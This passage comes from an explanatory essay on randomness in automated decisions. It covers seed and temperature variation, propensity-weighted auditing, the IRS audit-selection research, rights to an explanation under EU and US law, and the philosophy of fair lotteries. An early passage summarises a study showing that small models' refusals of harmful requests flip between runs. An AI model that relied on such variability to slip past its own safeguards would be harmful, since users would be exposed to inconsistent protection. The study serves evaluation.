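JEV, one of the 13, changed its answer on 24 questions across the three runs, even though its scores were nearly identical (88.30%, 87.98% and 88.14%). An auditor should also be a little suspicious of perfect repetition, because a service that stores and reuses its earlier answers would score 100% for consistency.

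*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested the safety of four small open models by sending them 876 harmful requests, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 5.1% among the five runs at temperature zero to 23.6% among the five at temperature 1.0. A single run of that model matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at 1.0.

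Some of that instability comes from the judge. When Larsen used a different AI judge on the Llama responses, the share of requests whose label changed rose from 27.3% to 32%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, at temperature 1.0, to compare the same pairs of answers. Across 29 tasks, the verdict flipped about 14% of the time on average. An auditor who uses an AI judge should therefore have it label the same output several times before attributing instability to the system under test.

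Reversed decisions in hiring studies don't always come from randomness. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, found that Llama-3.1-8B reversed 29.6% of its decisions between pairs of candidates, and Mistral-7B 41.4%, when the résumés presented the same competence differently. Those reversals measure sensitivity to wording and layout, and a model with no randomness could produce them. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) uses fresh runs to check cases where two screening procedures disagree about an applicant, so that a chance result isn't mistaken for a difference between the procedures.

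Disagreement tends to cluster in a few cases. The AI judges were perfectly consistent on many tasks and split almost evenly on others, and the clinical agent in *Instability Floors* decided 75 of 96 combinations of case and action the same way every time. Larsen's models were least consistent on copyright requests, while none of the self-harm requests fell below the study's threshold for stability. It therefore makes sense for auditors to run every case a few times and use the remaining runs on those where the results differ. But this works only for common disagreements, since even ten runs would miss the repair agent's closures 89% of the time.

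### Using past draws to test another policy

Random choice also gives auditors evidence that an agent that always sent an engineer would never collect. At beta 5, the agent randomly assigns 37% of tenants a booked visit, much as an experiment would. To use this evidence, the auditor needs the propensity of each decision, the probability the system gave the chosen action when it chose it.

Suppose the ombudsman asks how many tenants would have had heating within a day if the agent had always sent an engineer. The log contains four records from different kinds of report:

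| Record | Action taken | Propensity | Heating back within a day | Weight | Weight × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Engineer | 0.50 | yes (1) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | Booked visit | 0.40 | no (0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | Engineer | 0.80 | yes (1) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| D | Engineer | 0.80 | no (0) | 1.25 | 0 |

Inverse propensity weighting works as follows:

1. Give weight zero to any record whose action differs from what the new policy would have done. This removes B.
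2. Give each remaining record a weight of 1 ÷ propensity. Record A had an even chance of getting an engineer, so it stands for itself and for one similar report that got something else.
3. Multiply each weight by the outcome, add up the results and divide by the number of records, including B. This gives 3.25 ÷ 4, or 81%.

The plain average for the three engineer visits, 67%, underweights reports like A, which were less likely to get an engineer. If the new policy is also stochastic, the weight is the new policy's probability for the action divided by the propensity. For the standard report, changing beta from 5 to 20 gives an engineer visit a weight of 1.43 and a booked visit a weight of 0.32.

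Four records are far too few for a reliable answer, but over many possible logs the errors average out to zero. This assumes one tenant's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. If the authority has only enough engineers for 60% of reports, for example, the log can't show how long people would wait if everyone were promised an engineer today.

### When the weights fail

Suppose the ombudsman asks what would happen if the agent closed every report like the standard one. A closure has a propensity of 0.0113, so its weight is almost 89. If a log of four such reports includes one closure, and that boiler came back on by itself, the estimate is that 2,218% of tenants would get their heating back. If the log includes no closures, which happens 96% of the time, the estimate is zero.

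A full year of 100,000 reports makes the method usable. If one in five of these boilers comes back on by itself, the estimate will usually fall within three percentage points of 20%. At beta 20, a year of records is useless for this question, because a closure occurs about once a century and would carry a weight of about ten million. Removing closing from the system's options is probably better for the tenants, but the authority then can't use its later records to test what closing does.

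Some randomized policies, such as Thompson sampling, never calculate the probability of the action they pick, so they have no propensity readily available to log. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tried to recover these probabilities on census data by simulating the selection 1,000 times at each step. About 75% of the estimates were zero, which made the weights unusable.

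Wrong propensities are harder to notice. If the supplier logs 0.80 for record A instead of the true 0.50, the estimate falls from 81% to 62.5%. The same problem arises when an official secretly redraws for friends. The log shows a 61.5% chance of an engineer, but the friends' true chance was 85.2%, so the weights overcount their visits by 38%.

A simple check catches widespread errors of this kind. For any one action, the average weight across all records, counting records of other actions as zero, should be close to 1. If the official redrew for everyone, the average for engineer visits would be about 1.38. Redraws for only 100 friends would barely change the average, so the check cannot replace proof that the logs are accurate.

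### How the US tax authority chooses whom to audit

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has to both find people who underpay and estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. Traditionally it used separate audits for the two jobs. Operational audits targeted returns that looked risky, while the National Research Program audited a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, drawn within groups of similar taxpayers. The random audits let the IRS estimate the gap for the whole country, but much of the auditing time goes to people who owe nothing more.

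Henderson and colleagues, a team from Stanford, the IRS and the University of Chicago, asked whether one selection could do both. The lead author, Peter Henderson, is also the Henderson of the earlier study of random seeds. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works like this:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. A formula turns the predictions into scores. In one version the score is exp(alpha × prediction), the same expression as in a softmax policy, with alpha in the place of beta.
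3. The method sorts returns with similar scores into bins and gives each bin a probability in proportion to its average score.
4. It draws a bin, then draws a return from that bin with equal chances for each.

High-risk returns are more likely to be selected, but each return has a known chance of selection. The researchers can therefore weight each audit by the inverse of that chance to estimate underpayment across all returns, including unaudited ones. They can also set a minimum probability for each bin, which prevents the enormous weights that the closures produced.

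The researchers tested the method on the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014. In each simulated year, an algorithm picked 600 returns from more than 10,000, and the results became available a year later. They repeated the simulation with 20 random seeds.

| How the algorithm picks returns | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Random error of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
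|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random picks | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, revenue setting | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier setting | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Bias here is the error that remains after averaging over the 20 seeds, and random error is the standard deviation across them. The first two rows estimate the average from the model's predictions, without inverse weights. The revenue differences among the first four rows are not statistically significant. Adaptive Bin Sampling therefore removes nearly all the bias with little or no loss of revenue, and it burdens fewer compliant taxpayers than a random sample does.

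Its estimates also vary much more from run to run. Combining the two kinds of error in the usual way gives a total error of about 25% for the steadier setting, 19% for picking only the highest predictions and 10% for adding some random picks. So in any single run, the biased estimates would typically have been closer to the truth. Henderson and colleagues still consider bias unacceptable for many public uses, and federal guidance from 2018 required unbiased estimates of improper payments. Their case is stronger when there are more audits. With 15,000 audits instead of 600, the random error would shrink to about a fifth if it followed the usual square-root rule, while a bias might well persist.

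The researchers wrote that the IRS was incorporating results from this line of research but would not directly use any model in the paper to select audits. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes how some of the same researchers traced a racial disparity in audits to the agency's secret selection algorithms and then modelled the effect of alternative policies.

Meanwhile, the IRS was redesigning its random audits in a partly similar way. *Tax Gap*, a 2024 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, describes a pilot that began with tax year 2019. The IRS chose 4,000 returns by the old method and 4,000 with AI. It drew 1,500 of the AI selections at random within subgroups, so that every return had a chance of selection, and chose the other 2,500 because they were likely to yield large changes. The pilot used separate samples for the two purposes, whereas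 Adaptive Bin Sampling serves both with one draw.

The IRS dropped the old method after that first year, before it had evaluated the new one. The smaller samples made some estimates much less precise. Research audits used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now include fewer than 500 a year. This more than doubles the margin of error for that group. GAO also found that no set of documents contained everything an analyst needed to run the models. GAO reports that by August 2025 the IRS had fixed most of the documentation, but work on a process for validating the models was on hold and the plan for evaluating the redesign was incomplete.

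The IRS had no better evidence for the other AI models it uses for its operational audits. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), found that the agency could not readily show whether these models improved on earlier methods.

Staff cuts then reduced the number of audits. Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, reports that the division for small businesses and the self-employed started no new examinations from March 2025 to the end of the fiscal year. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS's research unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI, and one model for prioritising audits may never be used because there may be nobody to carry out the audits. Officials also warned that fewer audits would leave too little data to retrain the models. The tax-gap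 update due in the autumn of 2025 had not appeared when Johnson wrote *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* (2026). The latest published projections still relied on random audits of returns from 2014 to 2016.

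## Explaining a random outcome to the person it affects

An audit can show that the repair agent closes 1.1% of reports like the tenant's, but that won't satisfy the tenant if a neighbour sent an identical report and got an engineer the same day.

The tenant may want to know why closing had a 1.1% chance at all. The authority has reasons for that, good or poor, and the tenant can criticise them. Or the tenant may want to know why the agent closed their report and not the neighbour's. The only answer the authority can give is that the tenant's random number was 0.993 and the neighbour's was, say, 0.412.

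A letter can easily confuse the two. "Our system found that your report did not need a visit" presents the result of a draw as a judgement about the tenant. That judgement is also false, because the agent rated closing the report as the worst of the three actions. "The closure was random" is true but leaves out that somebody chose the odds.

### Random, arbitrary and noisy

The tenant will probably call the closure arbitrary, which can mean that nobody could predict it, that no rule constrained it, or that nobody had a good reason for it. The tenant couldn't predict the closure, but a rule did constrain it, because the policy fixed the odds in advance. The serious charge is the third one, that nobody had a good reason for the closure.

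A random decision isn't arbitrary if there is a good reason to randomize. Inspecting finished jobs at random, for example, keeps contractors honest. A rule that closed reports based on a hash of the flat number would be arbitrary even though its results were predictable.

Noise is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree, such as when two housing officers would treat the same report differently. The agent's draws look much the same to an outsider, but nobody chose how often the officers disagree, and reducing that disagreement would take training, guidelines and time. A manager can change beta in a minute, and is therefore accountable for leaving it at 5.

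The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew a further distinction in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). People choose when they take an option because they prefer it, and pick when the options are equally good but they must take one, like a shopper facing a shelf of identical tins of soup. It makes no sense to ask the shopper to justify taking one tin rather than another.

An authority that describes its draws as picking is only partly right. It had no reason to favour either of the two tenants, but the agent rated sending an engineer far above closing, so it had a reason to choose between the actions and drew anyway. If the authority had one engineer left and two identical reports, it would have to pick, and John Broome's theory of claims explains why a lottery may then be the fair way to do it. But the authority was not short of engineers. Picking would describe the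 draw much better if the authority removed closing as an option and the other two actions had equal values.

### The lottery over which model to install

Even if a system always gives the same person the same answer, that answer may also be due to chance. Models that are about equally accurate can give different answers for individual people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose two models are each right about 900 of the same 1,000 loan applicants, so both have a reported accuracy of 90%. They give the same answer for every applicant if they make the same 100 mistakes, but different answers for 200 applicants if their mistakes don't overlap.

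In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun used data on criminal defendants to measure how often similarly accurate models disagree. They compared the most accurate simple model with others whose accuracy was within one percentage point of it. One of these contradicted the best model's prediction for more than 17% of the defendants, and 44% of defendants received a contradictory prediction from at least one of them. The researchers searched for the models that disagreed most, so two models trained in the ordinary way would usually disagree about fewer people.

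Applicants rarely learn that a loan decision can depend on the random seed used to train the lender's model. The lender uses one model, which gives an applicant the same answer every time, so replaying the decision doesn't reveal the role of chance. Software that explains the model's output will give a plausible reason for a refusal, such as a short credit history, without revealing that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. To find that out, the lender would have to train several models and compare their decisions for each person. It has little to gain from disclosing that many of its refusals depended on the seed.

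The repair agent's draw is easier to discover. It is also less harsh in one way, because the agent draws again for each report, while an applicant who loses the lottery over models loses again with every application to that lender.

Some philosophers think this repetition matters more than the arbitrariness. In their view, one arbitrary refusal by a private employer or lender does not in itself wrong the applicant. A lender with a poor test fails to serve its own interests, and applicants have no right to have it pursue those interests efficiently. Discrimination does wrong people, and breaking a promise about how the selection will work can too, but neither wrong depends on the decision being arbitrary. However, when many lenders buy the same model, or train different models on the same data, the same people are refused everywhere. Shutting people out of credit or work altogether is a serious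 harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule does not provide one. Even a rule that serves the lenders well may not justify that harm.

On this view, randomness can help keep an applicant from being shut out by every lender. If ten lenders each refuse a borderline applicant with probability one half, using independent draws, all ten refuse about once in a thousand cases, whereas they would always all refuse if they shared a single model that rejects the applicant. The draws must be independent because if all ten lenders decided by hashing the applicant's name with the same function, an applicant refused by one would be refused by all.

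The view fits the housing authority less well. A private lender may owe a stranger nothing, but a landlord usually has a duty to repair its tenants' heating, so even a single closure can wrong a tenant. Tenants also can't ask another landlord to repair a broken boiler. They can report it again, though, and the second report has only a 1.1% chance of closure.

### Can anyone justify a draw to the person who loses it?

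A critic of random decisions could argue as follows:

1. The authority can justify a harmful decision to a person only by giving reasons about that person's case.
2. The number that came up in a draw is not a reason about anybody's case.
3. The number determined that the agent closed this report.
4. Therefore, the authority cannot justify the closure to the tenant.

The premise about the number is hard to deny, since 0.993 has nothing to do with boilers. A defender might reply that drawing 0.993 became a fact about the tenant's case, just as holding the winning ticket is a fact about a lottery winner. But the ticket matters only because of the lottery's rules, so the defender still has to justify the rules that gave the tenant's number its effect.

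The number explains why the two neighbours got different outcomes, but reports were at risk of closure only because the authority chose to keep closing on the list of options, and the authority is responsible for that choice. If it had removed closing and changed nothing else, 0.993 would have brought the tenant a booked visit.

The first premise, that a justification must give reasons about the individual case, is the weakest. Someone summoned for jury service can't find out why she was drawn instead of her neighbour, because there is no reason. But she can find out why courts select jurors by lot, and most people would accept that as a justification. An honest contractor can likewise accept a random inspection. In both cases, the reasons justify the procedure that produces the result. Anyone who holds the first premise would have to reject random jury selection too.

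This reply works only for procedures backed by good reasons, and those reasons must remain convincing when someone explains them to the person who lost. Some of the repair agent's possible reasons meet this test much better than others.

- **The entropy bonus.** The authority could tell the tenant that the training objective rewards spread-out choices. But by the agent's own estimates, always sending an engineer would have been better, and the tenant can fairly ask who gained from the draw.
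- **Exploration.** The authority might learn how often boilers come back on by themselves. That is a real reason, but mainly a benefit to later tenants, and this tenant never agreed to take part in an experiment.
- **Protection against wrong scores.** Suppose the authority uses the quantilizer described earlier, which closes 10% of these reports, instead of all of them, when an error makes closing look best. The authority can then truthfully tell the tenant that the draw reduced the risk to people with this very report.

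The quantilizer provides the strongest answer. It never closes this kind of report when the scores are right, so any closure shows the authority that something is wrong with the scores. The tenant then has a good complaint about the scores, even if the draw was a sensible precaution.

So the critic's conclusion is too general, but it is correct about the agent with beta 5 and values 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, unless the authority can find a better reason than the bonus.

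A good reason for drawing lots may not be a reason to let the result stand. If the authority randomized as a precaution against wrong scores, it can still send an engineer once the tenant complains, because the draw has already served its purpose and doesn't require anyone to stay cold. An inspection lottery, however, would lose its effect if contractors could avoid inspection by complaining.

### Why judges draw lots for cases but not for verdicts

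Courts have long faced this problem. Samaha, in *Randomization in adjudication*, describes deciding a case by coin flip as one of the most serious forms of judicial misconduct. In 2007, for example, the Supreme Court of Virginia removed Judge James Michael Shull for tossing a coin to settle a dispute between parents over Christmas visits, and for having a woman lower her trousers in the courtroom to show an injury.

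Most courts assign cases to judges by lottery, hundreds of thousands of times a year in the United States. Samaha points out that because judges differ in ability and ideology, these lotteries also randomize some of the results. Suppose one judge would allow 70% of a certain kind of appeal, and another would allow only 30%, all of which the first would also allow. A random draw between the two judges then determines the outcome of 40% of the appeals. For the people in that group, the assignment has the same effect as a coin toss over the verdict.

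Samaha accepts this but still defends the practice. Good judges are scarce and can't be divided up, so a lottery gives each litigant a fair chance of getting one. It also roughly preserves the mix of judges that political appointments produced, and lets researchers compare how different judges handle similar cases. Samaha tentatively thinks a complete ban on coin-flip verdicts may be the best rule for judges who make mistakes and need public confidence.

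A more important difference for the repair agent is that a judge assigned by lottery still has to hear the case and give reasons, which a higher court can check. If a coin toss decides the verdict, the court can check only the toss. Luck still plays a part in the assignment lottery, since a litigant in the 40% who loses for good reasons would have won for good reasons before another judge. But the loser at least learns what counted against the appeal and can dispute it.

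The repair agent makes its random draw after weighing the report, which makes the draw more like the coin toss. An authority could draw first instead, by assigning each report at random to one of several housing officers, who would then decide and explain the decision. Every tenant would get reasons, but some would still have a cold flat because of which officer they were assigned, and the authority could no longer state the odds in advance.

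Judges are much more tolerant of lotteries that other officials run. Samaha found it nearly impossible to find a case in which an American court struck down an official decision for being deliberately randomized. So a tenant who sued over the closure would probably do better to rely on the landlord's duty to make repairs than to object to the draw.

### The European right to meaningful information

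People affected by automated decisions have some legal rights to an explanation. A question under each is whether the authority could simply write, "You lost a draw in which the chance of closure was 1.1%."

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her little except that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was good.

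The Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, because otherwise she can't effectively contest the decision. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

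The judgment concerned a score, not a draw, so applying it to the repair agent requires some interpretation. If the authority were in an EU country, it would probably have to disclose the draw, because the draw is part of the procedure it actually applied. Sending the tenant only the three estimated values would repeat the credit company's mistake, because those values suggest that an engineer was on the way.

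But the one-sentence letter probably isn't enough either, because it gives the odds but not how the tenant's data led to them. A better letter would explain that the agent read the tenant's message and the boiler's service record, rated sending an engineer today as the best option and closing the report as by far the worst, and then chose at random with chances of 61.5%, 37.3% and 1.1%. It would add that this tenant got a worse result than other people with the same report because of the draw, not because of anything in the report.

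The suggestion about different data needs care when a policy is random. Suppose that mentioning a baby in the flat would have lowered the value of closing from 0.2 to 0.05. The chance of closure would then have been 0.54% instead of 1.13% for every tenant with this report, which is useful to know. Whether mentioning the baby would have changed the result depends on the number drawn. With 0.993, the agent would have booked a visit, but with 0.999 it would still have closed the report. The result also depends on the order in which the programmer listed the actions. If closing had come first, with the lowest numbers, neither draw would have closed the report. The authority should therefore explain how different data would have changed the odds, and avoid telling tenants that a different message would have kept their report open.

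In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk objects to this kind of "what if" explanation in general. It can help people get what they want, but it also implies that something about them caused the unfavourable result, and it gives those who run the system power over how people behave. For the closed report the implication is false, since the neighbour's message was the same. Pamuk proposes that governments instead justify the system as a whole, in terms the public can understand and by standards set through politics. That would answer the tenant's question about the 1.1%, but the tenant would also need information about this particular draw to know what happened to the report.

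The style of the letter may matter less than its writers hope. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) showed people fictional automated decisions, such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account, with different styles of explanation. The style affected how just a decision seemed mainly when participants could compare several. Those who saw only one, as a tenant who receives a single letter would, reacted more to the situation itself. One method the paper reviews is to show the person the most similar earlier case, which here would be the neighbour's report and the engineer who came that afternoon.

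The tenant may ask for proof that the neighbour's report was identical, but that report is the neighbour's personal data. Under the 2025 ruling, an organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal other people's data or trade secrets must give the information to the data-protection regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority can't refuse outright, but the tenant may have to rely on the regulator's comparison.

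### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation (*Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). When an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, a person affected by it can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also applies when an official makes the final decision using the system's output. It doesn't apply where the GDPR already gives the person the same right.

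"You lost a draw with these odds" would explain one main part of the closure, but it would leave out that the system set the odds as well as making the draw. If an official had approved the closure, the explanation would presumably also have to include that approval and the official's reason for letting a low-rated action stand.

The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and that date still formally applies to Article 86. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. According to a Council of the European Union working paper, written while the change was still a proposal, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. The working paper doesn't bind the courts,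 but on this reading the right to an explanation is in force and nobody can use it yet.

Some people will wait longer, because the Act generally applies to high-risk systems already in use by December 2027 only once their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. The authority might also argue that repairs fall outside the Act's list, which includes access to essential services. It is not obvious whether a visit from a heating engineer counts as one.

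### American credit-denial notices

The American rules on credit are older and more specific. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes them as they stood in September 2023. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific principal reasons, not just its general policies. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason.

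Suppose a lender's randomized policy refuses 60% of applicants who have a short credit history, and would refuse 10% of them if their history were longer and nothing else changed. Credit history then accounts for about 50 of every 60 refusals in the group. "Limited credit experience" is a fair reason to put on the notice, but the random draw also mattered, since 40% of the same applicants got the loan. An accurate notice would probably have to mention both.

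A refusal is harder to explain when the applicant has an excellent record. Suppose the policy still refuses such applicants 1% of the time. One method in the official commentary on Regulation B is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. This applicant is above average on every factor, so the lender has nothing to list, and any factor it listed anyway would make the notice false. The lender could truthfully write only that the applicant lost a random draw, but that reads more like a general policy than a specific reason for refusing this applicant.

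Telling applicants that they lost a draw would also do little for the two purposes that O'Shaughnessy reports for the rules. One is to help people correct mistakes or improve their credit, but all an applicant can learn from losing a draw is to apply again. The other is to discourage discrimination, but a lender could hide a discriminatory refusal by writing "lost a draw" unless it also had to prove that the draw was honest.

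The lender also could not argue that its system prevents it from giving a better explanation. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rules, stated that a lender must give accurate reasons even if its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. That statement was about opaque models, and a random draw with known odds is not opaque. But the same approach suggests that a lender that cannot give a specific reason for refusing its best applicants should stop refusing them at random, by removing refusal from their possible outcomes.

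## When allocating by lottery is fair

The housing authority had an engineer for every report like the tenant's, so closing that report helped nobody else. Suppose instead that only one engineer visit is left today and two tenants have sent identical reports. One of them will spend the night in a cold flat whatever the authority does. Most people would accept a coin toss here, and the philosopher John Broome has a theory of why they are right to.

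### Broome's argument

Broome set out the theory in papers of 1984 and 1990, which Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, quotes and defends. The argument has five steps:

1. Some of the reasons for giving a person a good are duties owed to that person. Broome calls these claims.
2. Fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength.
3. When a good is scarce and nobody can divide it, no way of handing it out achieves this.
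4. Giving each claimant a chance in proportion to the strength of the claim goes part of the way.
5. A lottery is therefore fairer than handing the good straight to one claimant.

Both tenants have a claim to the engineer because their landlord has a duty to make repairs. If one flat is nearer the depot, that is also a reason to send the engineer there, but it isn't a claim, because the authority doesn't owe a tenant anything for living nearby. Broome says claims can come from need, rights or a debt of gratitude, but he doesn't give a complete list.

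The second step is to distinguish outweighing a claim from satisfying it. In ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, the authority adds up the reasons on each side, follows the heavier side, and gives the lighter side no further weight. Broome thinks this ignores that the claims belong to different people. If one tenant's claim is slightly weaker and the authority simply sends the engineer to the other tenant, the weaker claim has been outweighed, but the authority has done nothing to satisfy it.

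Because proportion is comparative, the authority would be perfectly fair if it sent the engineer to neither tenant. Broome accepts this odd result. But claims also create a separate requirement that people satisfy them, which is the reason to use the slot. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) applies the same distinction to a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that one should save the five without tossing it because the greater good overrides fairness.

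The fourth step is the most disputed. Broome calls a chance a "surrogate satisfaction", and several philosophers take him to mean that a chance is itself a share of the good. That idea is easy to attack, because after the draw one tenant has a warm flat and the other has nothing. Piller thinks it misreads Broome. On Piller's reading, a lottery treats the tenants equally in how the authority chooses between them, though not in what they end up with, while sending the engineer straight to one tenant treats them unequally in both respects. The loser's 50% chance then needn't have been worth anything. But this reading requires equal treatment in the choice to matter for its own sake, and anyone who denies that will think the lottery no fairer than picking the nearer flat.

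None of this supports a lottery when there is enough for everyone. An authority with an engineer for every tenant can satisfy all the claims fully and equally, so closing 1.1% of the reports at random is less fair and worse for the tenants.

### A life against a finger

When claims are unequal, Broome suggests a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims get higher chances. The philosopher Brad Hooker finds this highly implausible. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save her life, another needs it to save his little finger, and a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger. A weighted lottery would give the second person about one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine while the first person dies. Hooker sees no reason to take that risk and thinks it is completely fair to give the medicine to the person with the stronger claim.

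Piller replies that the example mixes fairness with benefit. Saving the life does so much more good that it would override fairness anyway, as saving the five does. A cleaner test is two people who finish a shared task early, so that one of them can go home. Piller agrees with Hooker that a weighted lottery could produce a seriously unfair result if one person did nine times as much of the work as the other. But if they did 51% and 49% of the work, Hooker's principle implies that the second person should get no chance of going home, which seems unfair.

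Piller argues that Broome's theory allows for holding a lottery when claims are nearly equal and skipping it when they are far apart. With claims of 51 and 49, skipping the lottery denies the person with the weaker claim a 49% chance, while holding it risks only a slightly unfair result. With claims of 90 and 10, skipping it denies that person a 10% chance, while holding it risks a very unfair result. The theory has no formula for deciding which loss is worse, so somebody has to judge. In his own summary, Broome recommends lotteries only when fairness is important and the claims are "equal or roughly equal".

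This deals with Hooker's example, but it leaves open how unequal claims can be and still count as "roughly equal". Holding lotteries only for exact ties would avoid the problem, but Broome objects that the tiniest difference between claims would then outweigh all the fairness a lottery brings. Piller finds this a good argument but concedes that it begs the question against someone who already agrees with Hooker.

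James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that, in practice, the right weights are almost impossible to calculate, and that a lottery with the wrong weights is unfair. Sharadin thinks this doesn't undermine Broome's account of fairness. Piller answers that some claims are easy to measure, such as those based on hours worked. Others may have no exact strength. If one person is about to lose an arm and another a finger, Piller would give the first person's claim a weight anywhere from about 75% to 98%, and suggests one could pick the weight at random from that range.

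Errors also do less damage in a lottery than in a ranking. Suppose two tenants' claims are scored 1.0 and 0.9, and the authority swaps the two scores by mistake. The tenant with the stronger claim would lose a guaranteed visit under a ranking, but under a weighted lottery their chance of a visit would fall only from 52.6% to 47.4%.

In *Taming Chance*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1987) associates lotteries with situations where people lack reasons for choosing one option over another, because they are uncertain or indifferent, or because the options can't be compared. For Broome, by contrast, the case for a lottery doesn't depend on ignorance. Even an expert who knew that two claims had strengths of exactly 51 and 49 would still have a reason to draw lots.

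Elster thinks people resist lotteries because they hate to admit that they have no reason left to choose one option over another, so they prefer what he calls "the rituals of reason". When a computer sends the last available engineer to a tenant who scores 0.731 instead of one who scores 0.729, the choice may be such a ritual.

### When a model estimates the claims

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, turn Broome's theory into a test for algorithms. A decision-maker has fewer places than claimants and fills them one at a time. At every draw, two conditions must hold:

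- A person with a stronger claim has a higher chance than a person with a weaker one.
- Everyone with a claim above zero has a chance above zero.

Giving all the places to the people with the highest scores fails both conditions, because everyone below the cut-off has the same zero chance. A lottery with equal chances fails the first condition, while one that sets chances in proportion to the strength of each person's claim meets both.

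Because they take Hooker's objection seriously, they also propose a partial lottery. In one version, half the places go to the people with the strongest claims. A weighted lottery allocates the other half among the next group, which contains as many people as there are places in total. If there are places for a quarter of the applicants, the top 12.5% get one for certain, the next 25% enter the lottery, and the remaining 62.5% get nothing. The two conditions then hold only inside the lottery. This gives "roughly equal" a definite boundary, though the designer has to choose it. It also reduces the effect of tiny differences in score, which at an ordinary cut-off can move someone from no chance to a certain place. Here they move someone from no chance to about half, or from about half to certain.

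Their second argument for lotteries is that the scores are only estimates. They tested it on Swiss unemployment data from 2003, imagining an agency that can offer help finding work to a quarter of the unemployed and wants to reach those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. They used records of 78,294 people who had received no such help, 44% of whom stayed unemployed that long. The success rate is the share of places that go to this 44%.

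One of their methods uses disagreement between models, known as predictive multiplicity, which also makes some loan refusals a matter of luck. They trained 11 models of the same type, each on a different random half of the training data. People ranked in the top quarter by all 11 models got a place. The remaining places went by lottery to people ranked there by at least one model but not all, with chances that depended on how many models had ranked them there. For comparison, they also ran lotteries of the same size among the people nearest the cut-off.

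| Type of model | Places filled by lottery | Share of all people in the lottery | Success rate, highest scores only | Success rate, lottery where models disagree | Success rate, lottery near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 6.8% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 15.0% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 39.0% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

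Using the random forest, the agency could fill 322 of every 1,000 places by lottery and still give 641 places to people who stayed unemployed, compared with 643 without the lottery. Filling every place at random would give about 440 to people in that group.

The lottery reduces accuracy so little partly because the predictions are weak. Even when places go to the people with the highest scores, more than a third go to people who would have found work within the year, so swapping one borderline person for another changes little. With a more accurate model, the same lottery would reduce accuracy more. The decision tree shows that the loss can also grow when a lottery covers most of the places. The experiment measures only prediction. Jain and colleagues assume that a person's claim depends on how long they would stay unemployed without help, so someone the programme could not help at all might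 still count as having a strong claim.

They also simulated how well independent draws keep people from being rejected by every lender or employer. In one simulation, a partial lottery that lowered each decision-maker's expected success by about 2% cut the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%, provided there were more than two decision-makers.

Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their argument for lotteries. A court has to find out whether the accusation against each defendant is true, and the answer doesn't depend on how strong anyone else's case is. Defendants aren't competing for a limited number of acquittals, so randomizing the outcomes would be unfair.

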